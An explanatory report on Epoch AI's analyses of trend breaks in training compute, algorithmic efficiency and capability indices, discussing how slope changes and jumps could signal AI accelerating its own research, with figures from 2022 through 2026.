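# Epoch AI's studies of trend breaks in training compute and algorithmic progress

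## Slope changes, jumps and what they could say about an intelligence explosion

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on AI models and fits trends to that data. It started work in 2022. Its *What is Epoch?* (2025) describes its mission as helping society understand where AI is heading.

Several of Epoch AI's studies examine trend breaks, dates at which a fitted trend changes its slope, its level or both. A 2022 paper split the history of machine learning into three eras, with breaks around 2010 and 2015. A break can mean that progress has become permanently faster, or that it jumped once and then continued at the old pace. The difference matters for judging whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

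### Training compute, doubling times and straight lines

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a model's final training run. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch counts only the final run because papers rarely report the earlier runs that developers often use to find good settings.

Many papers don't report training compute, and Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) describes two ways to estimate it. An analyst who knows the model's architecture and the number of training steps can count the operations directly. Otherwise, the analyst multiplies the length of the run by the speed of the chips and by a guess at the share of that speed the run actually used. Epoch often assumed a share of 10% and sometimes had to guess the chip from the year of the paper.

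*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) draws trend lines for training compute that rise from about 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in the 1950s to about 10²⁴ in 2022. The increase is about nineteen orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A linear axis cannot show both ends clearly, so analysts plot the logarithm.

A second convenience follows from this. The doubling time is the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If compute starts at C₀ and doubles every D months, then after t years it has reached

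C(t) = C₀ × 2^(12t/D)

and its logarithm is

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + (12 × log₁₀ 2 / D) × t.

The right-hand side is a constant plus a multiple of t, so its graph is a straight line. Steady exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, which adds a fixed amount to its logarithm. Growth rates are commonly quoted as either a doubling time or an annual factor, and setting t to one year shows that a doubling time of D months corresponds to an annual factor of 2^(12/D). With a doubling time of six months, compute grows by 2² = 4 times a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Small differences in doubling time have a large effect on the annual factor, because halving the doubling time squares the factor.

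### Four shapes of trend

On the logarithmic scale the simplest history is one straight line, log C = a + bt, with a single growth rate throughout.

A slope change is a trend break after which growth is faster or slower, with no sudden shift in level. A jump is a break at which the level shifts at once, whether or not the growth rate changes too. If the growth rate stays the same, a log plot shows two parallel lines with a step between them, and a 100-fold jump is a step of two orders of magnitude. A slope change and a jump can happen on the same date, so that the new line starts higher and climbs faster. Economists make a related distinction between growth effects and level effects.

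Hyperbolic growth has no single break. Its growth rate keeps rising, so that the fitted curve, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), reaches infinity at the finite date t₀. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the shape to a short equation that many models of AI progress share:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant, and r is how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If r = 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

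Few if any researchers expect capability to become infinite at t₀. They use a hyperbola because it may fit a long stretch of history better than an exponential does, and they assume that some limit will take over before t₀. Many growth paths also lie between the exponential and the hyperbola. If each turn of the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many turns fit in before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each turn adds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth can still outrun every exponential. A search for hyperbolas alone could therefore miss an explosion that was well under way.

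The shape of a trend also depends on what the vertical axis measures, and capability, unlike compute, has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. An acceleration in one capability score might therefore not appear on a different scale.

### How analysts choose between the shapes

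A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so judging curves by fit alone favours the most flexible one. Analysts correct for this in several ways.

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, starts from how well a curve fits and takes off a penalty for every extra parameter. In its usual form the signs run the other way and the lowest score wins:

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

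where n is the number of data points, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of the squared misses. A slope change needs two parameters more than a straight line, one for the date of the bend and one for the new slope. With 100 models in the dataset, the bend earns its place if it cuts the squared misses by about 9%. With 16 models it has to cut them by about 29%. A short record can therefore hide a real break simply because there are too few points to pay for it.

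Predicting data that were not used in the fit is a harder test of a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to eight candidate curves, including a straight line, a line with one possible bend, a pair of independent lines and a hyperbola. It fits each curve to the early part of the record, measures the curve's prediction error on models from the following six months, then adds one more observation and repeats the process until the data end. An overly flexible curve tends to do badly on this test because it fits chance variation in the earlier data that does not recur.

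The ranking may still depend on one unusual model. To check, Epoch's researchers dropped observations one at a time (or, for daily data, in blocks of 10%) and looked at whether a different curve ranked first. They counted a curve as plausible if it beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. Several curves remained plausible. Two separate lines did best on three of the four capability measures, but other upward-bending curves came close.

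Resampling also gives the error range on a slope. Using a method called the bootstrap, Sevilla and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from their list of models, fitted a line to each, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, because their two ways of estimating compute had differed by about that much on the few papers where they tried both. The range measures the uncertainty in the slope once the analyst has chosen the trend's shape and which models belong to it, but it doesn't account for errors in those choices.

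### What an intelligence explosion would look like in the data

An intelligence explosion here means rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves the research that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. An intelligence explosion need not begin with a machine as capable as the one Good described.

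The loop can run through different parts of the economy, which affects where to look for signs of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes loops that include chip-making, or the whole industrial base, from narrower ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software alone could plausibly sustain accelerating progress even if the stock of hardware stopped growing. In that case, the trend in training compute might not bend, and the signs would have to come from measures of algorithms or capabilities.

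One approach is to look for a lasting rise in the growth rate, because in a feedback loop each improved model helps build the next, so progress should become faster and stay faster. A jump can more easily have other causes. A laboratory may make one discovery, or train one model with far more computing power than the last, and growth can then continue at its old rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for why Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend: a fluke, an unusually large training run, models learning general skills for long tasks, or the start of a feedback loop. Todd thought the first two most plausible and proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

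Later models can help distinguish a jump from a slope change, because after a pure jump they stay above the old line by a constant margin, while after a slope change the margin widens. In April Anthropic fitted two connected lines to its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which of three dates the company chose for the bend. By September, newer models sat above the old line by roughly the same margin as before, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reinterpreted the apparent slope change as a one-time event that had shifted the whole line upward.

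Other people would take the jump itself more seriously, for two reasons. It shows at once, where a slope change takes time to emerge. And it could carry AI past the point at which AI starts to do much of the research. At 4x a year, a 100-fold rise takes about 3.3 years. Suppose the level at which AI can greatly speed up research lies somewhere in that stretch. A steady trend would approach it over years, with weaker systems to learn from along the way, and a jump in capability would skip them. (A jump in compute is weaker evidence, since capability does not rise in proportion to compute.)

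How much weight this deserves depends on r in the equation above. The proportional growth rate is k × Aʳ⁻¹. If r is 1.5, a tenfold jump in A multiplies the growth rate by about 3.2. If r is 1, the jump doesn't change the growth rate, and if r is below 1, the jump lowers it. A jump leads to faster growth only if the feedback is already strong enough for growth to accelerate without it, or if the jump crosses a threshold that changes the equation. The jump then brings the explosion forward by the number of years the old trend would have taken to produce the same increase in A.

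### How long a slope change stays hidden

Suppose training compute has been growing 4x a year and the rate then rises to 8x, which shortens the doubling time from six months to four. After t years, compute is (8/4)ᵗ, or 2ᵗ, times what it would have been on the old path. The table compares this change with a 100-fold jump after which growth stays at 4x a year, with compute on the day of the break set to 1.

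| Time since the break | Old trend | Growth rises to 8x a year | Gap | 100-fold jump, growth still 4x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | 100 | 100-fold |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4-fold | 200 | 100-fold |
| 1 year | 4 | 8 | 2-fold | 400 | 100-fold |
| 2 years | 16 | 64 | 4-fold | 1,600 | 100-fold |

After six months, the gap is still within the factor of two that Epoch allows for error on a single compute estimate. It reaches that limit after a year and grows to fourfold after two. It takes more than six and a half years to match the gap the jump creates immediately.

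More data shortens the wait to detect a slope change, but only by a limited amount. Averaging many models partly cancels the errors in their compute estimates. If estimation error were the only noise, nine independent estimates made around the six-month mark would be enough to detect a 1.4-fold gap. But models from the same year can differ a hundredfold in compute for reasons unrelated to the trend. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that push estimates in the same direction, such as those caused by a shared wrong guess about chip use.

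This delay weakens Anthropic's reasoning in April that if its index showed no acceleration, the company could be fairly sure AI was not accelerating its research. The inference is sound for acceleration that began a year or two ago, but more recent acceleration would not yet show in the index. Anthropic also noted that the slope leading up to a model reflects the work that went into building it, not what that model will contribute to its successors. In September the company acknowledged that its indicators lag, which would make very recent acceleration hard to detect.

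The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, but its estimate remains highly uncertain even after a full year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The spring jump may account for some of that rise, because a straight line fitted to a short period with a step in the middle is steeper even if nothing else has changed. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

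On the same day, 5 November, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It also considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, nearly four months before the review was published.

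## What the record of training compute shows

### Two early estimates that disagreed

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. On the fitted trend, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than tenfold a year.

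Both ways of estimating compute give about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for AlexNet. The first counts operations. Training made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, and processing each image took about 0.75 billion multiplications and as many additions, or 1.5 billion operations. Training roughly triples that count because it also propagates errors back through the network. The second uses hardware and time. Training ran for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), which would have done about the same number of operations at a third of their rated speed. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, and errors of that size matter little over a 300,000-fold rise.

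By 2021 the trend seemed to have stopped. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) counted about ten doublings in the compute used for the largest training run between 2015 and 2018, and less than one between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Continuing the earlier trend would have required a training run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

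### A bend around 2010 and a step in 2015

To get a longer view, Sevilla and colleagues gathered 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. They chose systems whose papers had, for example, more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. They used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which were too recent for that test. They excluded five systems with unusually little compute for their date, then fitted a separate straight line to the logarithm of compute in each period.

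| Period | Models in the fit | Doubling time | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all sizes | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5x |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72 regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3x |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | 16 large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3x |

Training compute before 2010 grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. OpenAI found a similar doubling time when it later added systems from 1959 to 2012 to its own analysis.

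The slope of the training compute trend changes around 2010, but Sevilla and colleagues saw no discontinuity there. The fitted lines nearly meet, although the method did not require them to. The earlier line ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the later one starts between 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP, depending on which models it includes. This two- to fivefold gap is small, since training compute can differ a hundredfold between models from the same year.

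A gradual change in research practice would produce this shape. Researchers were training neural networks on GPUs by 2006, six years before AlexNet, where many accounts of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) begin. Some networks from 2010 had nine hidden layers to AlexNet's eight. Moving the start of the fast period from 2010 to 2012 changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. According to OpenAI, most large results used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014 and 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016, after which new training methods let many more chips work in parallel. People bought more hardware and learned how to use it, which is enough to explain the faster growth without feedback from AI.

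The late-2015 break, which began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, is a jump followed by slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues describe its size inconsistently. They write in their abstract that the new large-scale models needed 10 to 100 times more compute, but in their conclusion that these models started two to three orders of magnitude above the old trend. The size depends partly on the date, because the gap between large-scale and regular-scale models shrank. In the lines fitted to 2016–2022, large-scale models start at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP and regular-scale models at 3 × 10¹⁸, about 1,300 times lower. By 2022 the lines stand at 6 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²², 30 times apart. At those rates they would have met around 2027.

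Training compute for regular-scale models doubled every 5.9 months after 2016, compared with every 5.3 months for all models before 2016, so growth outside the large-scale models did not speed up.

Larger budgets most likely caused the jump. AlphaGo Zero cost about $35 million and AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft, about $12 million, according to rough outside estimates. A company can raise the level of compute at once by spending far more on a flagship project than anyone has before, but repeating the increase is much harder. Sevilla and colleagues list budget caps among the possible reasons for the slower growth that followed, along with the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of running very large clusters, and companies keeping their biggest models secret. They add that the slowdown could also be noise, since there are so few models.

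The jump also helps explain the two earlier results. Amodei and Hernandez fitted one line to data from before and after the jump, which made the line steeper, while Lyzhov measured growth from the higher level that followed it. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their own data to the period Amodei and Hernandez had studied and treated all the models as one group, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the original 3.4.

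### How far the 2015 jump depends on sorting

The weak point is the selection of the large-scale group. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the models that seemed to stand apart on the chart, then chose a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. The threshold is a Z-value of 0.76, meaning that the logarithm of a model's compute must be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for models published around the same time.

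That is a low threshold, since about 22% of cases in a normal distribution lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. In the 2016–2022 data, 19 of 79 models did, or 24%. Splitting any single group of models at that threshold produces two groups with different averages, so the gap alone cannot establish that there were two trends.

Sevilla and colleagues tested other cutoffs. Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 enlarged the group from 20 models to 32 but only raised its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The doubling time is therefore not very sensitive to the cutoff, but this doesn't establish that the models form a distinct group. Sevilla and colleagues name 13 systems that could reasonably be classified either way and say they are not confident in the distinction.

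Record-setting models, each of which used more compute than every model before it, give better evidence because nobody has to sort them into categories. The trend line for 2009–2016 ends at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the next starts roughly 300 times higher, at about 10²¹ FLOP, even without AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. The doubling times are almost the same, at 7.2 months for the first line and 7.5 for the second. By this measure, compute jumped in 2015 but its growth rate did not change. However, the two lines are based on only seven and nine models, and a few unusually large projects can dominate a list of records.

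Newer data make the jump look less sudden. Epoch AI's current table lists SNM-skip, a language model from December 2014, at 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Fan, the October 2015 version of AlphaGo, at 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. SNM-skip was thus trained on nearly the same scale ten months before the proposed start of the large-scale era.

### What a larger dataset changed

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98. It estimated that training compute grew 4.1x a year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x), consistent with the earlier result.

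Epoch also compared a steady exponential with a slope change, a jump and a hyperbola. The exponential had the best BIC score, 2.7 points ahead of the hyperbola, 6.2 ahead of the slope change and 9.5 ahead of the jump. On held-out data, the hyperbola had a very slightly smaller error. When Epoch resampled the models, the jump beat the exponential in 46% of samples and the slope change beat it in 42%. Epoch concluded that no alternative was robustly better than steady growth, but it could not rule out an acceleration.

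For the curve with a slope change, growth after the break is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. Some of the resampled fits put the break as late as October 2023, which leaves few models for estimating a new slope.

This comparison starts in 2010, so it cannot test whether the trend broke that year. Epoch noted that the slow growth before 2010 and the fast growth after it might be parts of one smooth acceleration, and left the question for later work. The question matters here because a feedback loop could produce smooth acceleration. Only 19 models in the 2022 dataset date from before 2010, too few to distinguish smooth acceleration from an abrupt break with much confidence.

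For the largest models, Epoch replaced the hand-picked group with frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when released. Their compute grew 5.3x a year on average between 2010 and May 2024, but growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after a break around 2018. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) had already found a slowdown in models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. In that data, a line with a bend fit better than a straight line by 32 points of BIC.

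The 4.2x figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch considers them atypical because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them changes which curve fits best, judged by the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

| Fitted curve | BIC with both AlphaGo systems | BIC without them |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 239.3 | 222.4 |
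| Slope change | 201.4 | 201.5 |
| Jump | 195.1 | 203.2 |
| Hyperbola | 276.1 | 261.6 |

The jump scores 6.3 points better than the slope change when the two Go programs are included, but 1.7 points worse when they are left out. Under Lohn's rule of thumb, a difference of 5 to 10 is strong evidence and one below 2 is insignificant, so the strong case for a jump depends on those two programs. Both curves score better than the steady exponential by around 20 points or more, with or without the programs, so the evidence for some break is much stronger than the evidence for its shape.

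Epoch AI has since sharply lowered its compute figures for those two programs. It now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, hundreds of times lower than the value used in the 2022 and 2024 analyses, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the new values are right, neither system was an outlier, since a Google translation model from September 2016 used ten times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The case for a jump in 2018 would then lose its main support.

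The stall that Lyzhov described would largely disappear too. The largest model up to May 2018 in the current table is an image classifier trained with 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 36 times as much two years later, which is growth of roughly 6x a year.

Epoch tentatively attributes the slowdown to a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, researchers' experiments were small compared with what the available hardware allowed. Once they saw that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly on modest GPU clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

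Language models later followed a similar course. Their training compute grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, but growth among the ten largest language models slowed to about 5x a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of any kind. Epoch is not confident in the overhang explanation. If it is correct, some of the fastest growth of the 2010s was a one-off catch-up that would have ended regardless of how AI's abilities changed.

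### Growth in 2026 and what could slow it

Growth at the frontier has held up since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. This series follows the five largest models at any time, so its measure differs slightly from the 2024 one.

Earlier forecasts were too low. In 2022 Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. Lohn had read the earlier slowdown as a sign that diminishing returns were already weakening the drive for larger models, but the growth since then gives little support to that reading.

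Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. So a break in the past year and a half could have gone unnoticed, including one around the jump in Anthropic's capability scores in spring 2026.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest known data centre has grown faster than chip supply, doubling every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

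Developers can increase training compute faster than the supply of chips grows for a while, by training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.7x a year, training time 1.5x and chip speed 1.4x.

Training time will probably stop growing first. A very long run ties up hardware while better chips and methods appear, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Training time has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, so frontier models would reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Training compute would then grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x, unless developers make up the difference with more chips.

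AI companies also can't increase their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4x a year, and the world's stock about 3x. If two companies started with a 20% share and these growth rates continued, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's total.

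Expanding total supply faster would take money and time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at five large technology companies is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger projects take longer to go from plan to product, and that investors unsure of their returns will prefer to expand in smaller steps.

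Once the leading companies have used up their room to grow, they could keep their compute growing 4x a year only by more than doubling AI capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Financial limits alone could therefore slow the growth of training compute around 2030, so a slowdown then would be only weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. If compute were still growing 4x or 5x a year well into the 2030s, that would suggest AI had changed the economy.

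## Whether algorithms and capabilities are improving faster

AI also improves through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach a given performance with less compute. Analysts can't count this progress the way they count FLOP, so they infer it by comparing models from different years. This is difficult because newer models usually use more compute and data as well as better methods.

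### An estimate from 231 language models

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained published image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Two years later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published computer vision results and estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every nine months.

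Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. The other symbols are constants, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

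They then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as enlarging the model and the dataset by a fixed proportion each year:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference date. Replacing N and D in the scaling law with these effective values and fitting the result to the models' losses gives a and b. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference date. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if physical compute stays fixed, doubling every ln 2/(a + b) years.

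The estimated doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted the performance of held-out models gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold, while physical compute rose roughly a million-fold. No two models in the dataset directly show an efficiency gain that large. The estimate also counts better training data as algorithmic progress, and because newer models tend to be larger, it is hard to separate the effects of better methods from those of scale. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this tendency could cut the estimated gain about tenfold.

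The formula assumes a constant rate, so it cannot show a trend break on its own. Ho and colleagues looked for one by letting the rate differ before and after the start of a chosen year, repeating the test for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was usually slight and was pronounced only for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their test had too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

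The 2017 result does not necessarily mean that progress became permanently faster. Data from before 2017 are sparse, so the earlier rate is poorly known. Also in 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. If a test allows only for a change of rate, a one-time jump could appear as faster growth.

### A jump inside the smooth trend

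To measure the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added a term to their formula that applied only to the 103 transformers in the dataset. They estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match an innovation's benefit, at 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). That is 2.85 doublings (log₂ 7.2), or about two years of average progress at 8.4 months per doubling. Because adoption took time, the jump is spread out in the data, and a straight line drawn through the whole period hides it.

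Experiments suggest that a few such changes account for most of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with and without later refinements, such as new activation functions and ways of normalising signals inside the network. Most refinements individually saved less than half the compute. Together, the refinements and the switch to transformers gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain over an LSTM, the leading earlier design, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains are multiplied.

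The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues set an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. With a harder target, which took both designs more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to 2017 compute levels gave a ratio of about 77.

Gundlach and colleagues then reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold up to 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and data, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters.

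If the extrapolation holds, a one-time jump in efficiency becomes harder to distinguish from a change in the rate of improvement. An innovation whose benefit grows with compute raises efficiency when it arrives and keeps raising it as developers train larger models. Algorithms would then appear to improve every year relative to the old design, even if nobody discovered anything new. Slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, which matters for whether a research feedback loop can sustain itself without more hardware.

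### A common scale for capabilities

Most benchmarks can distinguish between models for only a year or two, because earlier models score close to zero and later ones close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, assuming that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with different units.

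The scale offers another way to estimate algorithmic progress. Models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models share methods and data but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute on capability. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At the frontier, capability rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what compute explained. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

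This is more than twice the 2.7x in the 2024 study, but it does not establish an acceleration. The estimates from the three families run from 4x to 20x, and their error ranges together span 1x to 50x. The studies also measure different things, because the 2024 study covered only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while benchmark scores also reflect improvements from later stages.

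Ho, Denain and colleagues also tested how soon the scale could reveal an acceleration. They simulated benchmark results in which the pace of model progress suddenly doubled, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. However, it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. If the chance of a real acceleration were 10% beforehand, a detection would raise it only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real one.

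When the researchers applied the method to real data, it placed a bend in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just below their alarm threshold of a doubling, so the method did not flag it.

### The 2024 break

Epoch AI found nearly the same bend in the ECI. The analysis used 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). A line with a bend did better than a straight line by 3.4 points of BIC, which is moderate evidence for the bend, and it did better in about 80% of resampled datasets.

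Epoch required the two lines to meet, so this fit could show a change in slope but not a jump. That constraint may explain why the estimated bend comes before the first reasoning models. OpenAI released those models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and even the late end of the 90% interval for the bend falls in August. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, a skill they learn largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. If scores jumped when these models appeared, the fitted line would have to bend earlier because it could not jump.

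Epoch AI removed the constraint in its April 2026 comparison of eight curves. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the four measures. These were the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time), and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

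Several estimates of the change in slope agree fairly well:

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta Stone scale | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| ECI, two connected lines | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| ECI, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| METR time horizon | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 4 months | 1.75 |

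They are not independent confirmations, since the first three rows draw on much of the same benchmark data.

The separate ECI lines come from an Epoch AI update with data up to 1 September 2026. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was about 4.7 points above the other line, equal to roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above where the old trend would have led. The initial 4.7-point jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

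### How much the index can show

Capability has no natural unit, so the slope change could partly reflect how the ECI is scaled. Epoch fixed that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. METR's time horizons, which are measured in minutes, offer a partial check. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability score, so a straight line on their scale corresponds to exponential growth in task length. The choice of scale affects the jump less than the slope, because reasoning models outscored non-reasoning models from the same months in late 2024, and they would still do so on any scale that preserves the ranking.

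A more serious limitation is that the three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. AI may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task developers chose to train for. Epoch's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tests models on unusual machine-learning tasks and showed no acceleration. It allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a break.

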